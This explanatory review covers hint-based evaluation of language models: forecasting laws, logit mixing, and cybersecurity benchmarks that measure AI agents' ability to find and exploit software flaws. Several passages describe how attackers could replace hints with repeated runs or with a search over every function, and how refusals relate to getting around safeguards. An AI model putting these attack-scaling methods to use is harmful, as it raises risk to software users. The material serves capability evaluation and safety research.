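To test the law, the researchers fit it to the smallest models in a family, set the hint level to zero, and compared its forecasts with the larger models' actual scores. They averaged the forecasts from masking and truncation. They fit the standard law to the same small models, using only their unaided scores.

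The median error was 4.3 percentage points for the hinted law and 21 for the standard law. The hinted law gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, the hinted law was off by 3.0 points and the standard law by 88.2.

These 19 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from five pairings of a model family with a benchmark, with more of the small models included each time. The researchers also chose pairings in which some models scored zero unaided and others did not, so the results apply mainly to families that are just starting to score above zero. The average also depends on errors that happened to cancel, and they may not cancel in another family. On the Delphi models, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave ones that were too high once the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted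 models.

Other methods for dealing with near-zero scores did worse than using worked solutions as hints. One method treats extra attempts as the hint, with each doubling of the number of attempts as one level. This generally improved on the standard law. Another method forecasts the surprisal of the reference solution and converts it to accuracy. On the Delphi models, this was off by 16 to 24 points because the conversion had to rely on near-zero scores.

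Written hints barely help the weakest Delphi models. They scored at most 12% even with the whole solution, so none of them has a threshold at a 50% criterion, and a sweep with truncated solutions can't rank them by threshold. When weak models do have thresholds, one may have a lower threshold than another only because it is better at reading a solution.

### Mixing in a stronger model

*Logit mixing* helps models that can't make use of a written solution. At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score called a *logit*. A higher logit means a higher probability. The evaluator runs a stronger model, the teacher, alongside the model under test and adds the two sets of logits:

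mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit.

Suppose there are two possible next words. The model under test gives the right one a logit of 0 and the wrong one a logit of 3, while the teacher gives them 2 and 0. Alone, the model picks the right word about 5% of the time. At H = 1, the mixed logits are 2 and 3, which raises the probability to 27%. At H = 2, they are 4 and 3, which raises it to 73%. As H grows, the teacher's logits dominate the mix, and every model's accuracy approaches the teacher's.

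For the Delphi models, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt. To get a fresh solution, the researchers presented the reference solution as the teacher's own earlier answer and asked it to solve the problem another way. They tested 29 values of H between 0 and 16.

This gave their best forecasts. When fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations, the law predicted the 25.9% accuracy of the 10²³-operation model to within 3 points. The standard law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²². When it was fitted to only the three smallest models, its prediction was too high.

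However, a threshold from logit mixing isn't a lower bound on capability in the usual sense. The teacher is given the solution and helps choose every word, so it supplies part of the ability under test. Users also can't give a model this kind of hint in a prompt. The method is useful for finding differences between models, but the threshold values are weak evidence of how much help any one model needs.

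#### Differences between training runs

The accuracy of the logit-mixing forecasts also depended on having several copies of each Delphi model, trained from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Averaging over the seeds gave a mean forecasting error of 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each budget, the error was 10.2 points.

Chance in training can therefore change hinted scores enough to spoil a forecast or a comparison of two thresholds. If a developer trains one model on each of two datasets and one model has a slightly lower threshold, the cause may be the seed rather than the data. The developer can estimate each model's threshold more precisely by running more attempts, but has to train more models to learn how much thresholds vary between seeds.

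#### When the same level gives unequal help

For the released families, the researchers used each family's second-largest model as the teacher and tested the method on AIME. In Qwen2.5, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels.

The smaller models' logits were closer together, so the teacher's logits had more influence on them. They hadn't overtaken the larger models. In the example above, a less confident model that gives the wrong word a logit of 1 instead of 3 would pick the right word 73% of the time at H = 1, compared with 27% for the more confident model. The measurements fit this explanation. At H = 1, when a model and the teacher preferred different words, the 0.5-billion-parameter model picked the teacher's word 51% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model picked it 37% of the time.

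The researchers then rescaled the teacher's logits at each step to match the spread of the model's logits. After this change, accuracy mostly rose with model size, and the forecasting error for the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 6.4 to 4.8 points. They devised the correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

Without this correction, the thresholds would have been misleadingly low for the smaller Qwen2.5 models, which were getting more help at each hint level. Written hints could have a milder version of this problem if some models follow the prompt more readily than others. Evaluators can check for it by sweeping several sizes of the same model family. If the smaller models have lower thresholds, evaluators should suspect the hint scale before concluding anything about the models.

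### Ranking models at the floor

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether hints can be used to rank models from different families that all score near zero without them. They chose seven models with unaided accuracies from 0.06% to 0.81% on AIME, and seven with unaided accuracies from 1.7% to 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. To find the true order, they ran 4,096 unaided attempts per AIME problem and 1,024 per Humanity's Last Exam question.

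They scored each ranking by *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Seven models make 21 pairs, so a ranking with 14 right and 7 wrong has a τ of 0.33. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and random rankings average 0.

Each model made one attempt per problem with a truncated solution as a hint, and the hint level varied from problem to problem. Compared with one unaided attempt per problem, this raised τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without hints, it took about five attempts per problem on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam to do as well.

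When the budget allows more attempts, the researchers make the rest without hints and combine the two scores. They weight the hinted score as equal to eight unaided attempts per problem, so with one hinted and eight unaided attempts, the two scores count equally. With more unaided attempts, the unaided score counts for more. A hinted score has less random error, but it may favour the wrong model, and repeating the hinted attempts doesn't correct that.

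The best hint level for ranking models depends on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking kept improving up to the full hint, but on AIME it was most accurate at a hint level of 0.7 and much worse at 1. This is probably because a model given the whole solution only has to finish the last step, so its score reflects careful reading more than mathematics. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about comparing models whose thresholds are near the top of the scale. The type of hint also matters. Masked solutions ranked the AIME models no better than a single unaided attempt did, because some model families gained more from them than others and the families' success curves crossed.

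When unaided scores are close to zero, the ranking they produce is itself questionable, so a hinted ranking that disagrees with it isn't necessarily the worse guide to ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% and its 32-billion-parameter model 2.4%, although the larger model did far better on AIME (13.3% to 0.7%). The ranking also depends on the number of attempts allowed. When the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 5 attempts succeeded, the ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking by average accuracy (τ = 0.62). With 50 attempts, the agreement almost disappeared (τ = 0.05).

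### When hints change the order

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) found a larger change of order between model families. It is mainly about giving automatic graders extra information, such as reference solutions, but it also uses those solutions to make hints for the models under test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each solution into three partial solutions, each containing the one before. The models, all from 2024, answered every problem eight times with zero, one, two or three of these hints.

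One test set, MATH-Adv, consisted of competition problems that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro both solved less than 10% of the time. Giving the models all three hints raised accuracy from almost 0% to about 80%. Pro's lead over Flash was clear only with one or two hints, and the models were hard to tell apart with none or all three. The pattern was much the same when other models wrote the hints.

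Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without hints, it did at least as well as Gemini Pro, but it gained less from each hint, and Gemini Flash eventually passed it by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is relatively strong on hard problems, while the Gemini models make better use of hints.

The evidence that GPT-4o does well on hard problems is weak. MATH-Adv contains only problems on which the two Gemini models had done badly, chosen without regard to GPT-4o's results, so the unaided comparison puts the Gemini models at a disadvantage. On a separate set of 148 olympiad-level problems, where a grader compared each model's solutions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, Gemini Pro had a higher win rate than GPT-4o even without hints (51.4% versus 40.2%).

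There is better evidence that GPT-4o benefits less from hints, since its win rate on the olympiad problems fell to 26.6% with three hints. A model with a lower threshold may therefore be better at using partial solutions without being better at the unaided task. A lower threshold is reasonable evidence of greater ability when the models belong to one family and were trained in the same way. Evaluators comparing models from different families should compare the whole success curves and check whether they cross.

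### Letting a base model finish an agent's work

A developer may want to compare *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training, called post-training, that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested whether hints can show which base model will make the best coding agent after post-training.

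The researchers replayed finished agents' successful attempts at fixing software. They ran the task's tests after every code change to find the *decisive step*, the first change after which the tests passed. A base model then received all the work up to that step and had at most three steps to finish the fix. The table compares six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

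| Base model | Unaided, one attempt | With the agent's earlier work, 16 attempts | After post-training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0% | 68.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2% | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0% | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0% | 26.5% | 38.8% |

Without help, five of the six models score zero, and the only one above zero ranks fourth after post-training. When the models start from the agent's earlier work, their scores put all six in the same order as after post-training. Across ten base models, the rank correlation with the post-trained scores was 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.952 when the starting points came from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding tasks. Too many attempts made the ranking less accurate. With 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified,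 the best models' scores bunched together near the top, and the correlation fell to 0.906.

There are only ten models, though, and their post-trained scores are far apart, so even a rough measure can rank them fairly well. The average score on an older multiple-choice benchmark had a correlation of 0.879, even though Yu and colleagues judged 43% of the questions they audited in it to be faulty. Not every coding test works, however: HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, had a correlation of −0.394. Each developer also used its own post-training, which could affect the final order. The researchers gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning and found the same order, but three models would match by chance one time in six.

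The base models also had help apart from the agent's work. The researchers told them in the prompt that the investigation was complete, asked for a single edit, and wrote the opening characters of each command for them. In a small trial, supplying those characters raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%. The models had no such help with commands at level zero, so some of the zeros in the unaided column may be formatting failures that it could have prevented.

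The study uses only one hint level, so it ranks the models without measuring their thresholds. It also tests whether a model can finish a repair, though finding the fault may be harder. Handing the work to the models at several earlier points would make this a hint sweep and show how much of the job each model can do.

### What a test on dangerous capabilities would need

Forecasting would be especially valuable for dangerous capabilities, because a developer could prepare safeguards before training a model that needs them. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test their law on safety evaluations but recommend doing so in future work. They suggest giving an agent part of a successful attempt and letting it continue, much as Yu and colleagues do.

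As a first test, an evaluator could fit the law to the smaller models in an existing family, publish a forecast for the largest, and only then run the safety evaluation on it. The models should share a training recipe, preferably with several seeds at each size. They should also not have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, a larger model might score lower because it refuses more often, and a hint might raise the score by making the request look harmless.

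Each task needs a verified solution to make the hints from. For a dangerous task, this means writing down a working method and keeping it secure. If experts can't safely check that the method works, the evaluator may have to use a harmless task that takes similar skills and show that success on it predicts success on the dangerous one.

Cost is another obstacle for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels would cost $330,000 to $550,000 for a single model. Starting partway through the attack would shorten the hinted attempts, and smaller models are cheaper to run, but a sweep would probably still need to use fewer levels.

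The forecast also has to be accurate at low success rates. An error of 4.3 points matters little if a model will solve half the problems in a mathematics test. But if a model is forecast to complete an attack 1% of the time and the true rate is 5%, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, not the 18% the forecast implies. A safety test should therefore report the law's median error and also how often, and by how much, its forecasts are too low.

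## Information levels in security evaluations of AI agents

Evaluators who test AI agents' hacking skills often use hint levels, because attackers learn more about a software flaw over time. A flaw that nobody but a possible attacker knows about is called a *zero-day*. Once someone has reported it and the developer has published a fix, it becomes a *one-day*, which attackers can still use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. An agent that finds zero-days is a wider threat than one that can only exploit one-days, because it endangers everyone who runs the software and not just people who update slowly. Evaluators therefore need to know which ability a score measures.

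### Cybench's guiding questions

An early form of these tests used questions to guide the agent through a task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams break into practice systems to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Without these questions, agents solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken its fastest team almost 25 hours.

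To measure partial progress, the researchers split each task into *subtasks*, a series of questions whose final answer is the flag. They recorded whether the agent got the flag unaided, whether it got the flag after working through the other questions, and what share of the questions it answered correctly.

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly. It couldn't say which file contained a flaw in the login system, but a later question named the file, and the model then identified the faulty part. A score of four out of five therefore doesn't mean the model could have done 80% of the work alone. Each question also had its own limit on steps, so a guided run could get more steps in total than an unguided one.

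### CyberGym's four levels

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, replaced the questions with documents about the flaw. Their benchmark contains 1,507 flaws in how programs use memory, taken from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the version of the program from before the fix but not the fixed version, which indicates that the input triggers the intended flaw.

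| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the fix | Searching for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words | Working from a public report |
| 2 | Also a record of the crash, with function names and line numbers | Working from a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the fix and the fixed source code | Attacking systems that haven't installed the fix |

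OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The crash record and the fix raised its success rate well above 9.4%. The model dates from 2025, so the differences between levels are more informative today than the rates.

The level-0 score understates how often the agent finds a flaw. The agent may look for any flaw at this level, but it gets credit only if its input stops working after one particular fix. Finding a different flaw that the fix didn't remove counts as a failure. This does happen. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions, and some of these led them to nine previously unknown flaws. The level-1 description therefore identifies which flaw counts, as well as helping the agent find it.

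The description may also remind the model of something it read in training. On flaws that became public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, the description nearly tripled the model's successes, from about 48 at level 0 to 133 at level 1. On the 142 flaws that became public later, successes rose only from 5 to 8. This difference between older and newer flaws could be chance, since the newer flaws produced so few successes. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer flaws at level 1 for four models and found no statistically significant difference.

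Changes to the setup mattered at least as much as the description. On a sample of 300 flaws at level 1, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Four agent programs running GPT-4.1 together solved 18.4% of their tasks, almost twice as many as the best one alone. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only about 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. An instruction to continue without asking might fix that problem, but a hint about the flaw wouldn't.

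To test discovery more directly, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw. They manually confirmed 7 zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5, with 4 in common. GPT-5 also did better at level 1, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. This is weak support, because two models would rank the same way on both tests half the time by chance. The confirmed zero-days are much better evidence that the agents can find unknown flaws.

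### What level 1 leaves for the agent to do

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested 12 configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models, all small enough to run on one graphics card. They ran each configuration three times on each of ten CyberGym tasks. They chose level 1 because it matches the position of a developer who has the code and a bug report. They argue that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution, namely the crash record and the fix.

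That choice suits a test of whether a model can turn a bug report into a working input. But in a test of whether a model can find flaws, level 1 also gives away part of the answer, because Wang and colleagues kept only flaws whose descriptions included information such as the approximate location and the cause. Accordingly, in almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the faulty function and correctly explained the problem. The runs differed in whether the model could then build an input that reached the flaw.

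On one image-file task, 13 of 36 runs never produced a file with the right opening bytes. The program rejected these files before reaching the faulty code, so all 13 runs failed. In one of them, the model submitted 243 files with the same mistake. CyberGym's next levels might not have helped, since the crash record and the fix concern the flaw rather than the opening bytes. A model that only needed a reminder to check the file format could therefore have a high threshold on this scale, or none.

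Some tasks also contained help that the level numbers don't reflect. On two of the ten, almost any input triggers the flaw, and 68 of 72 runs succeeded. In a third task, the source files happened to include a compiled copy of the program, which 27 of 36 runs used to test inputs. Across all configurations, 85.2% of runs succeeded on the six easier tasks and 18.8% on the other four. These newer results can't be compared directly with GPT-4.1's 9.4%, because the ten tasks were chosen to include several that strong agents usually solve.

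### From no information to a full report

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485. The agents were tested at four information levels: no information, the general category of weakness, the category plus the title of the original report, and the full report. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

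| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |

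Without information, the best agent succeeded on five tasks and the others on zero to two, so many agents tied. Many also tied when given only the category. With the full report, the agents succeeded on 13 to 27 tasks. Zhang and colleagues expect this pattern to reverse as agents improve, with scores bunching near the top when agents have the report and spreading out when they don't.

The full-report scores separate the agents better, but they don't show which agent is best at finding flaws. Codex CLI with o3 ranked first without information but fourth with the report. The GPT-4.1 agent found nothing without information but ranked third with the report. Across the eight agents, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.24. This doesn't prove that finding and exploiting flaws are unrelated, because one or two lucky successes could change the order in the first column.

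At the full-report level, the agent also receives the program that will check its exploit, along with any details it needs, such as the identifier of a record to delete. It has to exploit one specified flaw, whereas at the lower levels it may find any flaw on the benchmark's list for that system. Access to the checking program may have helped a lot, since the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent tested its exploit before submitting in 20 of its 27 successes. To isolate the effect of the report, an evaluator would have to provide the checking program at every level or at none.

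One title also revealed more than the researchers intended because it included the flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code used this number to open the official web page about the flaw, read a summary, and then succeeded. With web access, this title helped nearly as much as a full report. Among the runs in which agents had to find a flaw, the researchers found 49 whose logs mentioned the correct CVE number. Only three of those succeeded, all on this task, so the leak barely affected the overall results.

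A hint that names the flaw's category is easier to replace with extra attempts. The list that BountyBench uses has fewer than 1,000 categories, so naming one provides at most about 10 bits if all are equally likely. A user who doesn't know the category could run the agent once for each. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, and report that naming the category raised the total value of the flaws found by all agents from $9,700 to $18,705. A few large rewards can dominate these totals, so the agents may not have found twice as many flaws.

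### Location and attempts in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapted CyberGym's levels to attacks on running systems. One part of the benchmark has 110 flaws in 15 web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks, where the agent starts from an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as it can.

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
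|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The entry point's address |
| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific flaws and other weaknesses |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six agents. Its average success rate rose from 16.1% at level 0 to 33.0% at level 2 on the web applications, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks.

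On the web applications, most agents gained much more from learning which pages had flaws than from learning the type of flaw. The level-1 hint raised one agent's score by almost 22 percentage points. This fits the level-0 results, where GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. On the networks, a map gave several agents little help, while naming specific weaknesses helped more clearly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble connecting general information to particular machines and planning several steps ahead. Level 1 therefore gives a very different kind of help in the two parts of the benchmark.

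Repeated attempts helped nearly as much as the largest hints. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5 scored 28.2% on the web applications and 43.9% on the networks without hints, close to its average single-attempt scores at level 2. An attacker who can run the agent three times and recognize a success would therefore get much of the hints' benefit without knowing anything about the flaws.

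Refusals can also affect such comparisons. On the networks, 12 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ended because the model refused to continue for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left them out of its score. In BountyBench, Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini. Leaving refusals out gives a better estimate of what the model can do if a user gets around its safeguards, while counting them as failures shows what an ordinary user would get. Since hints can change how often a model refuses, evaluators should report refusals separately at each information level.

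### Help that is already present at level zero

In all these benchmarks, someone has already found the right version of the target software and got it running. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents do without this preparation. It gave five models only the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in the built-in software of internet-connected devices such as routers. The agent had to identify the device, obtain its software, get it running without the device, and trigger the flaw.

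Given three attempts at each flaw, the models succeeded in 8 of 150 model-flaw combinations (5.3%). In 45.3% of runs, the agent built a substitute for the real software and demonstrated the flaw on that. He et al. gave no credit for the last two stages in these runs, but a less careful check might have counted them as successes.

The 5.3% can't be compared directly with CyberGym's scores, because the targets are different and device software is especially hard to run outside the device. It does show that preparing the target can be a large part of the work. Whether this preparation counts as a hint depends on the attacker. A website is already running when someone attacks it over the internet, but someone studying a router's software has to set it up first.

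### OpenAI's cyber ranges

AI developers use hint levels in their own safety evaluations too. OpenAI (2025), in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, describes tests on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One imitates a small online shop, and the other is a simpler exercise with two machines. OpenAI ran the models in three ways:

- **Unaided:** the model received the goal and access to the first machine.
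- **With hints:** it also received a rough plan.
- **With solver code:** it received part of a program that solves the task.

The researchers allowed 12 attempts for the first two conditions and one for the third. Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either range unaided or with hints, but both usually succeeded with solver code. OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a high risk of carrying out cyber operations autonomously. This conclusion and the models' weak results on professional capture-the-flag tasks supported its decision to rate them below the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

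The final results don't show all the progress the models made. In the online shop, the plan helped both models reach more intermediate milestones, but both got stuck when they had to run their own code on the web server. In the simpler range, o4-mini reached every milestone without hints but couldn't exploit the final flaw. Earlier models had trouble even with solver code, partly because they didn't always read it properly.

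OpenAI used a high threshold as evidence of low risk, but a hint sweep provides only a lower bound on the model's ability. Thirty failures in the online shop don't rule out a success rate that would matter to an attacker. If the true rate with the rough plan were 5%, 30 runs would have a 21% chance of producing no successes, but an attacker making 12 attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one. OpenAI also cautions in the system card that better elicitation could substantially raise the capture-the-flag scores.

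### How to read a success at level 2

In AgentCyberRange's level-2 web application tests, GPT-5.5 was told which pages had flaws and what type of flaw each page had. It exploited 33.0% of the flaws on average.

| Claim about GPT-5.5 | Does the 33.0% support it? |
|---|---|
| It can exploit some flaws once someone identifies the page and the type of flaw | Yes, for about a third of the flaws in this benchmark |
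| It would find a third of the unknown flaws in a similar application | No, because it didn't have to find these flaws, and it scored 16.1% when it did |
| It can tell a flawed page from a safe one | No, because every page on its list had a flaw |
| It can't exploit the other two-thirds | No, because more attempts or a better setup might have worked |

The two scores give a rough estimate of how often the agent could find the flaws itself. If it can exploit a flaw equally well whether it finds the flaw or someone points it out, it found about half of the flaws it could exploit (16.1/33.0). The estimate is rough because flaws that are easy to find may also be easier to exploit, and because the hints save steps in runs limited to 150 steps.

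The level-2 score is more directly relevant to one-days. When a public report names the page and the type of flaw, an attacker has this information before using the agent, so level 2 effectively measures what the agent can do for that attacker without extra hints.

An attacker may also be able to replace a hint about location with a search. With open-source software, they can list every function and tell the agent to examine each one as if it contained a flaw. In a program with 4,000 functions, this takes 4,000 runs. The run on the flawed function should be about as likely to succeed as a run with a real hint, since the agent sees the same prompt. Such a search is harder on a website whose code is private, because finding the hidden pages is a large part of the task.

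The search also needs a way to reject false alarms, because almost all of the 4,000 prompts would be wrong. A program can easily check a crash, but a person may have to judge each report of a flaw that lets one user see another's data. An evaluator can measure false alarms by giving the agent the same prompts with the fixed versions of the code, which CyberGym already includes, and counting how often it still reports the flaw. To claim that an agent finds unknown flaws, the evaluator would also need its results at level 0, with credit for any real flaw that a person or a program can confirm.
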